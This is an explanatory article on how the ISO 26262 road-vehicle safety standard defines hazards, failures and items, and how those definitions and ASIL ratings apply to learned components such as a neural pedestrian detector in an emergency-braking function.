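# Hazard definitions in road-vehicle safety standards and their application to machine-learning components

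## Road-vehicle safety standards and learned components

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it start by listing hazards, which the standard defines as potential sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. This definition suits a brake controller, because its designers specified in advance what it should do and can recognise when it does something else. Cars now also have components whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Such a component can miss a pedestrian even though no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. It is debatable whether that miss is a malfunction, and so whether ISO 26262 covers the resulting harm.

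### The standards and the people who write them

A safety standard is a published set of requirements and methods for keeping the risk from a product acceptably low. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 26262. Its Technical Committee 22 deals with road vehicles, and that committee's Subcommittee 32, which is responsible for electrical and electronic components, prepares the standard. Agreeing on a standard takes years. The committee studies a first draft until its members reach consensus, and the national bodies then vote on a draft international standard and later on a final draft, each of which needs 75% of the votes cast (ISO, 2026).

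ISO (2019) describes its standards as "voluntary in nature", and legislation takes precedence over them. The binding rules for vehicles come from governments and treaty bodies. For example, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) governs the approval of emergency-braking systems in cars and light goods vehicles. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

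Manufacturers follow ISO 26262 anyway, in large part because of liability law. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), EU law at the time made a manufacturer liable for damage from a defect in its product even if it was not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, made an exception for a manufacturer that could prove that the state of technology at delivery gave it no way to avoid or notice the defect. The car industry regards ISO 26262 as the written form of that state of technology, according to a legal article from the conference organiser IQPC. A firm that had ignored the standard would presumably struggle to use this defence. Compliance also matters commercially, because vehicle manufacturers use it to decide which components and suppliers to accept, according to *Functional safety for road vehicles*, a page from DNV, a certification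 company that sells such services.

Five standards matter for what follows:

- **IEC 61508** is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in any industry. ISO 26262 is its adaptation to road vehicles.
- **ISO 26262** first appeared in November 2011. That edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg; the second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), took in trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles and left out only mopeds.
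- **ISO 21448** (2022) deals with the safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF: harm from a system that works as built but has a gap in its specification or a limit to its performance.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** came out in December 2024 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) and adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that use artificial intelligence. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue on a narrower agreement than a full standard needs.
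- **UL 4600**, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, concerns vehicles that drive without human supervision. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. The revision of Part 1, the vocabulary that defines "hazard", began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence. Part 1 of the new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was still a working draft when its comment period closed in March 2026. Part 8, on supporting processes, is further along, and ISO lists 14 October 2026 as the start of its twelve-week ballot. The scope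 statements of both drafts still refer to hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour".

### What a learned component is

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), one of the earlier studies of how the standard fits machine learning, distinguishes two kinds of software component. A programmed component is written in a programming language by a person or a code generator, while a machine-learning (ML) component is a trained model.

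One example of a learned component is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To create the training data, engineers collect images and have people draw a box around every pedestrian. A training program runs the network on a batch of these images, computes how far the network's boxes are from the hand-drawn ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this step many times; Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) used up to 50,000 repetitions in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. The network is then installed in the car with its final weights. For each new image, it returns boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software discards every box that scores below a threshold the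 engineers have chosen.

To learn how good the model is, the engineers run it on test data, labelled images that they kept out of training. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box well enough. (The usual rule is that the area the two boxes share must exceed half of the area they cover together.) Two kinds of error remain, and each has its own rate:

miss rate = pedestrians missed ÷ (pedestrians found + pedestrians missed)

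false positives per image = boxes with no matching pedestrian ÷ number of images

If the test images show 1,000 pedestrians and the model finds 930 of them, the miss rate is 7%. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false boxes but also makes the model miss more real pedestrians, so a miss rate means little without the number of false boxes at the same threshold.

A single average also hides how much the error rate depends on which pedestrians the testers count. Feifel and colleagues list ten published detectors with their results on CityPersons, a standard collection of street images. The detectors date from 2018 to 2022, so the results are old by the standards of the field. Each result is a miss rate averaged over nine settings, ranging from one false box per hundred images to one per image. For pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, the averages ran from 8.7%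 to 11.0%. For those less than 65% visible, they ran from 32.6% to 53.3% among the nine detectors with a published figure.

An error rate is also only an estimate. If the 1,000 pedestrians in the example were a random sample of everyone the car will ever meet, the true miss rate would probably lie between about 5.4% and 8.6%. But the sample is not random, because it includes only people who happened to pass the engineers' cameras. Salay and colleagues make the same point about training data, which cover only some of the inputs that a component will meet on the road and may not be representative. They add that the data may include too few dangerous situations because those are rare, and conclude that engineers have to assume an ML component will fail from time to time.

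A neural network contains no rules that a person could read. An assessor can find the line in a conventional program that decides when to brake, but in a network the corresponding knowledge is spread over the weights. Training is also unstable because a second run on the same data can produce a model with a quite different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

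### Where learned components sit in a vehicle

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated vehicle's software as a chain of modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a picture of the surroundings. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path and a speed. As of January 2026, this modular design was still predominant, and more and more of the modules used learned models, mainly because these are more accurate than the older methods. Several simple assistance functions need no learned model.

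The alternative, known as end-to-end driving, uses a single network for the whole chain. Salay and colleagues already cited a network that produced steering commands directly from raw sensor data. With such a network, an assessor has no separate pedestrian detector to test, and Ullrich and colleagues observe that the lack of modules adds to existing concerns about safety and explainability.

How much depends on a wrong output varies with the role left to the human. The customary scale comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from 0 to 5:

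| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects at any time |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and can reach a safe stop unaided | Nothing, within those conditions |
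| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards the system does the driving while it is switched on, and from Level 4 it must drive without relying on a human to take over. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the German Road Traffic Act treats the two cases separately, with one group of sections for highly or fully automated driving functions and another for autonomous driving in specified operating areas.

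Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic-sign recognition. Learned models already recognize signs in cars on the road, but the result goes to a display and the driver decides how to use it. A highly automated vehicle acts on the model's output without a driver checking it. They argue that either the model must make no errors or a monitoring component must catch its errors and intervene in time.

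### An emergency-braking function

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a convenient case for trying out the standards because it has few parts and a clear purpose. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) gives that purpose as avoiding an impact with a pedestrian or making it less severe.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built and fully documented such a function. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against putting it in a real car, but its design follows an architecture from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They class it as Level 1. SAE's own scale would put a system that intervenes only momentarily at Level 0, and ISO/PAS 8800 likewise mentions emergency intervention systems separately from Levels 1 to 5. Under either classification, a person is driving the car.

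The function has these parts:

- a radar, which detects and tracks objects ahead of the car;
- a calculation of the time to collision for each object on a collision course;
- a forward-facing camera;
- a pedestrian detector, which is a neural network that works on the camera image;
- a check on whether the image resembles the training data at all, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage;
- a braking module, and the brakes themselves.

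Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its radar detects an object on the road 50 metres ahead. The time to collision is 50 ÷ 13.9, or 3.6 seconds. This is below the 4-second limit, so the function checks the output of the pedestrian detector. If the network returns a box for a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image, the braking module applies the brakes at full power. If the network returns nothing, the function takes no action and leaves the response to the driver.

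Such a function can go wrong in two ways. The first is failing to brake when a person is in the way, which Borg and colleagues call a *missed pedestrian*. The network may return no box, or one with confidence below the threshold, or the safety cage may reject a good image. A correct box that comes too late is little better. Feifel and colleagues calculate that at 30 km/h on a slippery road an emergency-braking system needs about 22 metres: 12 to brake, 4 travelled while the computer processes the image, and 6 for the car's front end and a margin.

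*Ghost braking* is the opposite error, in which the car brakes hard though no person is there. In SMIRK, the term covers cases in which the network mistakes a real object on a collision course, such as an animal or a traffic cone, for a pedestrian. The designers assume that the car has other systems for large animals. On a fast road with another vehicle close behind, a sudden full stop can kill. Feifel and colleagues distinguish false bounding boxes that are poorly placed on or near a real pedestrian from "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian and disrupt driving the most.

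A pedestrian detector that meets SMIRK's requirements will still make occasional errors. Borg and colleagues set limits on both missed pedestrians and false positives for objects that the radar has flagged as less than 4 seconds away. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false positive rate may not exceed 0.1% per image within 80 metres. These limits apply to single images, but the camera delivers ten a second, so the detector may miss a pedestrian in one image and still detect them in another. The requirements therefore also limit misses across consecutive images. In 99% of sequences of five images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

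## How ISO 26262 defines a hazard

The current edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, has the same definition of a hazard as the 2011 edition: "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". A note under the entry restricts this definition to the scope of ISO 26262 and gives a more general one without the condition on cause, "potential source of harm". ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for committees that deal with safety in their standards, also uses the general definition.

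A standard for vehicle electronics has to limit what counts as a hazard, because any car moving in traffic is a potential source of harm. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of safety engineering, describes the same difficulty in aviation. One definition counts a system state as a hazard if that state, together with some plausible state of the surroundings, is enough to cause an accident. An airliner's routine flight would then be a hazard, since the aircraft could fly into a storm. The chapter limits the term by effect, to things that substantially raise the risk, while ISO 26262 limits it by cause, to harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour. Engineers need a baseline to apply either definition, because they have to know what the risk was before it rose or what a component such as a brake was meant to do.

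### Harm

Both editions define harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". Guide 51 and IEC 61508 also include damage to property and to the environment. *Definitions and Terminology* adds to these any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider deleterious.

Limiting harm to people excludes relatively few malfunctions of moving cars, since a car that brakes, steers or accelerates when it should not will usually endanger somebody. People outside the car count as well. ISO's note on *controllability*, the ability of those involved to avoid harm by reacting in time, mentions the driver, the passengers and persons in the vicinity of the vehicle. But if an automatic parking function scrapes a garage wall at walking pace, the damage to the wall is not harm, and the engineers record a hazard only if a person could have been standing between the car and the wall.

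### The item and the vehicle level

In ISO 26262, an item is a system or combination of systems that carries out a function at vehicle level and to which engineers apply the standard. The 2018 edition also allows an item to carry out only part of such a function. A system needs at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Anything inside an item is an element, which the 2018 edition defines to include systems, components, hardware parts and software units.

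In ISO 26262 terms, the emergency-braking function SMIRK would be an item, and its radar, camera and pedestrian detector would be elements. Because the definition of a hazard refers only to the item, the hazard is the car's failure to brake. A neural network's failure to return a bounding box for a pedestrian can contribute to that hazard but is not a hazard in itself.

Part 3 of the standard requires engineers to define hazards at vehicle level. One reason is that electronics mostly injure people through the car's motion, so a wrong number in a computer's memory is dangerous only if it changes what the car does. Defining hazards this way also keeps the list of hazards short. For example, an electric motor that strengthens the driver's push on the brake pedal can stop working because a wire breaks, a sensor sticks, the program crashes, or for many other reasons. All of these failures have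 the same effect on the car, so the engineers record a single hazard, loss of brake assistance, and look for its causes later.

Working at this level also lets engineers start before anyone has designed the electronics. In Part 3 of ISO 26262, they first define the item, then analyze its hazards, and then write the functional safety concept, which sets out how the item is to stay safe. A hazard list made in this order remains valid if the manufacturer later changes the supplier of the brake controller.

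How dangerous a hazard is depends on the situation in which it occurs. Loss of brake assistance injures nobody in a parked car, but it could kill someone on a long descent with a queue of traffic at the bottom. ISO 26262 calls the "combination of a hazard and an operational situation" a *hazardous event*, and engineers rate these events rather than hazards alone.

### Failure, and the chain that leads to it

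Both editions define malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". In the 2018 edition, a failure must result from a fault, but unintended behaviour need not.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 defines a *failure* as the "termination of an intended behaviour" of an element or an item "due to a fault manifestation". A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. According to a note in the 2011 edition, a fault can manifest itself as an error, which can ultimately cause a failure.

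The brake with the electric motor shows how the chain runs:

1. A solder joint cracks in the sensor that measures how far the driver has pressed the pedal. This is the fault.
2. The controller reads a pedal travel of zero although the driver is pressing hard. This is the error.
3. The motor adds no force, so an intended behaviour has ended. This is the failure.

The chain can repeat from one level of the design to the next. According to another ISO note, an error state in a subsystem can result in a fault for the system that contains it. A chain that starts in a solder joint can therefore spread from the sensor to the brake controller and then to the item, so that the car brakes less than the driver expects.

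The cracked joint is a random hardware fault, which appears in some cars but not others. A programming mistake is systematic, because every car with the same program has it. ISO's introduction to the 2018 edition includes both kinds of failure in functional safety. In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, likewise traces malfunctions to random hardware faults or systematic defects.

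Deciding what counts as a fault takes some judgement. Every failure has many causes, most of them ordinary, such as a pressed pedal, a steep road or a battery supplying 12 volts. *Definitions and Terminology* points out that engineers identify the faults among these causes either by looking for particular types of anomaly or by comparing what happened with a specification. The word "abnormal" in ISO's definition involves the same comparison. The 2011 edition also defined *anomaly* as a condition that deviates from expectations, which could be based on requirements, design documents, standards or experience. ISO removed that entry in 2018.

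A second change in 2018 affects how the standard treats incorrect specifications. The first edition defined failure as the termination of an element's ability to perform a function "as required", and a note added that incorrect specification is a source of failure. In 2018, ISO redefined failure in terms of a fault and replaced the note with one stating that the termination can be permanent or transient.

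Suppose engineers specify that the brake motor should switch off below 5 km/h to save energy, forgetting that drivers may need to hold a heavy car on a slope. The motor follows its specification exactly, and a car rolls into someone. Under the 2011 note, this is a failure caused by an incorrect specification. Under the 2018 wording, it is a failure only if an assessor can identify a fault. The assessor could still call the mistaken requirement a systematic fault. The introduction to the 2018 edition gives some support for this, because it lists requirements specification among the development activities that influence functional safety. Removing the note therefore makes the case less clear but does not plainly exclude it.

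### Unintended behaviour

The definition of malfunctioning behaviour could also cover the car on the slope. Nobody intended the car to roll away, so one could call this unintended behaviour without deciding whether there was a fault.

Whether ISO 26262 covers the injury depends on what "design intent" means, and ISO's vocabulary does not define the term. If the design intent is the written specification, the motor did what its designers intended when it switched off, and the standard does not cover the injury. If it is the purpose behind the specification, which was to let the driver stop the car and keep it still, the motor malfunctioned. A written specification is easier to audit. The purpose is closer to the ordinary meaning of "intent", but engineers may disagree about it after an accident, when money is at stake.

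ISO 26262 appears to allow for malfunctions without a faulty part. Its scope covers hazards from malfunctioning electronic systems, "including interaction of these systems". Two systems can each meet their own specification and still interfere with each other, as when one slows a wheel to stabilise the car while another adds engine power to hold a set speed. ISO also acknowledged, in a note to the 2011 edition's definition of error, that an error can arise from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault. For example, a working radar in a steel-walled tunnel might report an object that is not there. If the car then brakes hard, it does something its designers did not want.

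The definition mentions unintended behaviour separately from failure, probably because a failure is the *termination* of a behaviour and some dangerous malfunctions terminate nothing. For example, when a short circuit applies the brakes on an open motorway, it starts a behaviour that nobody requested. The definition would need a term for such cases even if faults caused all of them, so the word "or" does not show that some malfunctions occur without a fault.

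Other entries in the vocabulary suggest that ISO 26262 is mainly concerned with faults and failures. *Exposure*, which engineers estimate when they rate a hazardous event, means being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". ISO defines a *failure mode* as the manner in which an element or an item fails to provide the intended behaviour. Ward's diagram of the causes of unsafe behaviour also suggests this focus. Ward divides unintended behaviour into malfunctions, which he assigns to ISO 26262, and malicious actions such as hacking, which he assigns to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. He leaves unsafe behaviour that the designers intended to ISO 21448.

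Read literally, the definition allows for a malfunction without a fault, but the concepts around it and the usual practice are designed for tracing faults. This difference seldom matters for conventional electronics, because a determined assessor can nearly always find a wrong line of code or a missing requirement and call it a systematic fault. It matters more for a trained model, which may malfunction without either of these.

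### What the scope leaves out

The scope statement in Part 3 of ISO 26262 also excludes hazards such as fire, electric shock, radiation, corrosion and toxicity, "unless directly caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electronics. These hazards mostly come from the materials and stored energy in a car, and other rules cover them. For example, UN Regulation No. 100 sets safety tests for electric car batteries.

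The scope statement uses "hazards" in the general sense of any potential source of harm, which is also how most engineers outside the car industry use the word. Under the standard's own definition, a fire that no malfunction caused would not be a hazard, so there would be no need to exclude it.

The other large exclusion is *nominal performance*, which is how well a system does its job when everything in it works as designed, such as how quickly working brakes stop the car. The 2011 edition excluded it "even if dedicated functional performance standards exist", and Part 3 of that edition listed brake systems and adaptive cruise control among the examples. In 2018 ISO deleted the sentence from the scope of Part 1, the vocabulary, but kept a shorter version, without the examples, in Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis. The deletion was therefore probably editorial.

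The standard is also limited to electrical and electronic systems. ISO says safety-related systems based on mechanical, hydraulic or pneumatic technology "can be considered" within its framework, but does not require this. The standard excludes electronics unique to special vehicles, such as systems designed for drivers with disabilities. Each edition exempts systems already in production or development when it is published, but it applies to later alterations to production systems, with a safety process adapted to the size of the change.

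### Testing the definition on brakes and batteries

Each of the following cases is a potential source of harm in the sense of Guide 51, but ISO 26262 classifies them differently. None of them involves a learned component.

| What happens | Cause | Hazard under ISO 26262? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake assistance stops | The controller of an electric brake booster crashes | Yes |
| Brake assistance stops | A hose splits in a vacuum-driven booster | No |
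| The battery catches fire | Its controller fails to stop the charging | Yes |
| The battery catches fire | A cell has a manufacturing defect and short-circuits inside | No |
| The car stops too late | The brakes deliver what their designers specified, and that is not enough | No |

If the controller of an electronic brake booster crashes, or a hose splits in a vacuum booster, the pedal suddenly needs far more force, and a driver who does not push hard enough may hit the car ahead. ISO 26262 covers the controller crash because it is an electronic malfunction. The split hose is a mechanical failure, so the standard offers at most a framework in which an engineer can consider it. If the vacuum booster has an electronic sensor that should warn of low vacuum and the sensor fails, the missing warning is a malfunction, which brings that part of the problem into scope.

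For battery fires, whether the exclusion applies depends on the tasks the designers gave the electronics. A battery controller that lets charging continue past the limit directly causes the resulting fire, so the exclusion does not apply. A defective cell, however, can burn while the controller works perfectly. If the designers also gave the controller the task of detecting an overheating cell and cooling the battery or warning the occupants, then failing to do so is a malfunction of the item. Because the fire still began in the cell, an assessor would have to decide whether the malfunction "directly" caused the harm. With a simpler controller that never had this task, there would be no malfunction.

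The following example illustrates the last row of the table. Two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, when their drivers brake fully 50 metres before a stationary lorry. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Car A has electronically controlled brakes designed for a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and they work as designed. It needs 55 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 30 km/h. Car B has brakes designed for 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in 43 metres. A fault in its controller reduces the deceleration to 7, so it also hits the lorry at about 30 km/h.

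The injuries would be much the same, but only Car B has a hazard under ISO 26262. Car A's brakes have a performance problem, which is a matter for braking regulations such as UN Regulation No. 13-H. This division is reasonable for brakes, because deceleration is simple to measure and a regulator can set a minimum for it. Where nobody has set a minimum, the definition is awkward because a designer can reduce what counts as a malfunction by specifying less. For example, an emergency-braking function designed only for daylight does not malfunction when it fails to brake for a pedestrian at night. ISO 21448 was written to address limits of this kind.

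### Where one item ends and the next begins

To apply the definition, engineers must be able to say which systems make up an item. That was fairly easy when steering, braking and engine control each had separate electronics. Ward says ISO 26262 was conceived in that period for "commodity" systems such as braking and steering. Manufacturers have since been moving functions onto a few powerful computers, each serving one zone of the car or the whole car. Ward asks, "So what is the 'item' now?", and adds that engineers also need to decide how far their safety activities should extend.

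If one perception system supplies a car's emergency braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, a frozen camera image affects all three. Emergency braking does not detect a pedestrian who steps out, lane keeping steers for a stretch of road the car has already passed, and cruise control closes in on a car that is nearer than the image shows. Engineers can draw the boundary of the system they are analysing in several places, and each choice has a drawback.

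They can treat the three functions as three items and make the perception system an element of each. This follows the standard most closely, since each item performs a recognisable vehicle function. But each hazard analysis then covers only one function going wrong, and the frozen image disables all three at once. A driver who could cope with poor lane keeping may not cope if emergency braking is missing at the same time. Someone also has to analyse the combination, which is in scope because ISO 26262 covers the interaction of systems.

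They can instead make all driver assistance a single item. One analysis then covers the combined effects, but it becomes very large, and every software update to any function reopens it. The design intent also becomes harder to state, because it has to cover everything the car does without the driver.

The third possibility is to treat the perception system as a separate item. This suits a company that supplies only perception, but the system has no actuator and performs no function that a driver would recognise. Its wrong outputs have no fixed effect on the car, so it has no vehicle-level hazards until somebody connects it to the brakes or steering. ISO 26262 lets suppliers develop such a part as a *safety element out of context* by assuming the requirements that the eventual item will place on it. The hazards in the supplier's analysis are then also assumptions, and the vehicle manufacturer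 has to check that they match the real car.

Moving the boundary can also change whether an event is a malfunction. Suppose the emergency-braking function wrongly requests a full stop and the brakes carry it out. If the item is only the brake system, it has responded correctly to the request. If the item includes the emergency-braking function, the same stop is unintended braking, which is a hazard. When two teams each set their boundary so that the event belongs to the other team's item, neither may record it.

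ISO changed one relevant definition in 2018, that of *cascading failure*, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. The 2011 edition covered only elements of the same item, while the 2018 edition also covers elements of different items. ISO also added examples of how a shared resource can make several elements fail together: one program corrupts another's data in memory they share, or water floods a compartment that holds two control units. These additions help engineers trace a fault from one function to another, but they do not specify where an item should end.

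### The third edition

The third edition appears to keep its focus on the item. DIN says Part 3 is to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

Part 5, on hardware, is at the same stage as Part 8. ISO gives both the same ballot date, so voting should end in early January 2027. According to ISO, Part 4, on system-level development, and Part 9, on safety analyses, were working drafts at the same stage as Part 1.

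In the drafts, the scope statements of Parts 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 all keep the condition on malfunction. The drafts of Parts 4, 5, 8 and 9 also keep the exclusion of nominal performance, in the same short form as in 2018. The draft of Part 1 lacks that exclusion, as the 2018 edition did. The committee could in principle reword the definition of a hazard without changing these scope statements. However, a definition without the condition on malfunction would reach well beyond the scope of the standard, and the committee would then have to restore the limit somewhere else.

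## How hazards are found and rated

Part 3 of ISO 26262 sets out a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers define the item, list its malfunctions, and combine these with driving situations to get hazardous events. They rate each event for severity, exposure and controllability, then use a table to convert the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events below level A get the label QM (quality management), meaning the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. The engineers write a safety goal for every other event.

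*Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies this procedure to nine driver-assistance systems, including automatic emergency braking, on a generic 40-foot city bus. Few ratings are published because most carmakers keep theirs private for competitive and liability reasons.

### From functions to hazards

The item definition describes what the item does, its limits and its connections to other systems. Engineers then ask how each function could deviate from the design intent. Many use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies a fixed list of guide words to every function.

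SMIRK's main function is to brake fully for a pedestrian on a collision course. The guide words "loss of function" give a car that does not brake, which is the vehicle-level effect of missing a pedestrian. "Less than intended" gives braking that is too weak, "when not requested" gives ghost braking, and "stuck" gives a car that keeps braking after the pedestrian has left the road. "Incorrect direction" produces nothing useful here because brakes can only slow a car.

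Becker and colleagues used seven guide words to find 235 malfunctions in 55 functions. Many of these malfunctions have the same effect on the bus. The team combined the full set with the results of STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands, and reduced them to 18 vehicle-level hazards.

Guide words can also describe perception errors. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analysed a driverless truck that follows a roadworks crew along the hard shoulder of a motorway. Their guide words for perception were "no", "nonexistent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small", which fit the ways a bounding box can be wrong. In one hazardous event, the truck is moving at 10 km/h and does not treat a person or animal in front of it as relevant, so it fails to stop. Either a broken camera cable or a badly trained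 network would produce this event.

Combining 37 malfunctions with the possible scenes and four operating modes gave more than 21,000 potential events for the truck, even though it drives itself at no more than 10 km/h. Automatic filtering left 1,462, and experts judged 750 of these hazardous. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) proposed starting from the car's motion instead. Poor lane detection, a wrong position on the map and a faulty steering motor can all take a car into the oncoming lane, and this method would record that event once. Six deviations from the intended motion, such as missing or improper deceleration, covered all 37 of the truck's malfunctions.

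### What engineers may take for granted

When analysing an item, engineers presume that every other system works correctly, provided it is sufficiently independent of that item. Graubohm and colleagues cite clause 6.4.2.3 of Part 3 for this rule. For SMIRK, this means presuming that the ordinary brakes still respond to the pedal, so a driver who sees the pedestrian can stop. Becker and colleagues reason similarly when they note that a loss of braking is easier to avert in a driver-assistance system than in the brakes themselves.

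The rule keeps the analysis manageable because engineers do not have to consider every combination of simultaneous failures. It does not apply to functions that share a perception system, because these are not independent.

When rating a hazard, engineers also have to ignore the item's own safety mechanisms, whether planned or carried over from an earlier model. SMIRK's safety cage, which rejects images unlike the training data, so does not lower the system's rating. The rating describes how dangerous the function would be without those mechanisms, and therefore how dependable they have to be.

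### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 has the following classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
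| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A higher controllability class means that fewer drivers can avert the harm. Between 90% and 99% of drivers can avert it in C2, and fewer than 90% can in C3. The standard assumes a driver who is fit to drive and properly trained.

Exposure is the likelihood of being in the driving situation, not the likelihood that the item malfunctions. Safety engineers usually treat risk as a function of severity and likelihood, a formula that *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) also gives. The three ISO 26262 classes leave out how often the item malfunctions. The ASIL instead determines how much work engineers must do to make a malfunction unlikely. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes the standard's risk assessment as implicit, with risk reduction and integrity merged into one rating. A pedestrian-detection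 network that misses 7% of pedestrians therefore gets the same ASIL as one that misses 0.01%, if they do the same job in the same car.

The exposure class depends on how finely an analyst describes the situation. Driving through a town with pedestrians nearby is common, but doing so at dusk, in rain, while a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from behind a van is very rare. If an analyst lists many such narrow situations, each could get a low class even if together they happen every day. Becker et al. and Bagschik et al. both warn that too much detail lowers the ASIL.

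Some functions exist only for rare situations. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applied the procedure to an evasive emergency manoeuvre. Exposure was so low that scenarios were rated ASIL A or QM, and the ratings were not enough to determine the safety goal. Fixed routes cause the opposite problem. A steep hill or a level crossing may be rare for the average vehicle, but a bus with one on its route meets it on every trip. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in the standard on this and used national averages.

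All three ratings rest on expert judgement. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 cases from industrial analyses of a single malfunction, unintended drive torque. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries. They had trained together and were checking finished analyses, so separate teams starting from scratch would probably agree less. Wu and colleagues also had nine large language models rate the cases, and misjudged controllability was a major source of error. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, they gave QM to 41% of the cases the engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C.

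### The rating table

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes how to check an entry by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. For example, S3, E2 and C3 add up to 8, which is ASIL B. An event with a zero in any of the three classes needs no ASIL.

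Half of the 36 combinations are QM and only one is D. A step in any class changes the sum by the same amount, so an event that can kill but is easy to control can get the same ASIL as one that causes moderate injuries and is hard to control.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives typical ratings. Inadvertent airbag deployment is ASIL D, loss of the brake lights is ASIL B, and failure of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A.

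### Rating the emergency-braking function

The ratings below are illustrative. They apply the classes to SMIRK's two errors, first in a car with a driver and then in a driverless car that uses the same pedestrian detector.

| Hazardous event | Who drives | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended full braking on a motorway, car close behind | Driver | 3 | 3 | 3 | ASIL C |
| Unintended full braking on a motorway, car close behind | Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 | ASIL C |
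| No braking for a pedestrian in town | Driver | 3 | 4 | 0 | QM |
| No braking for a pedestrian in town | Nobody | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |

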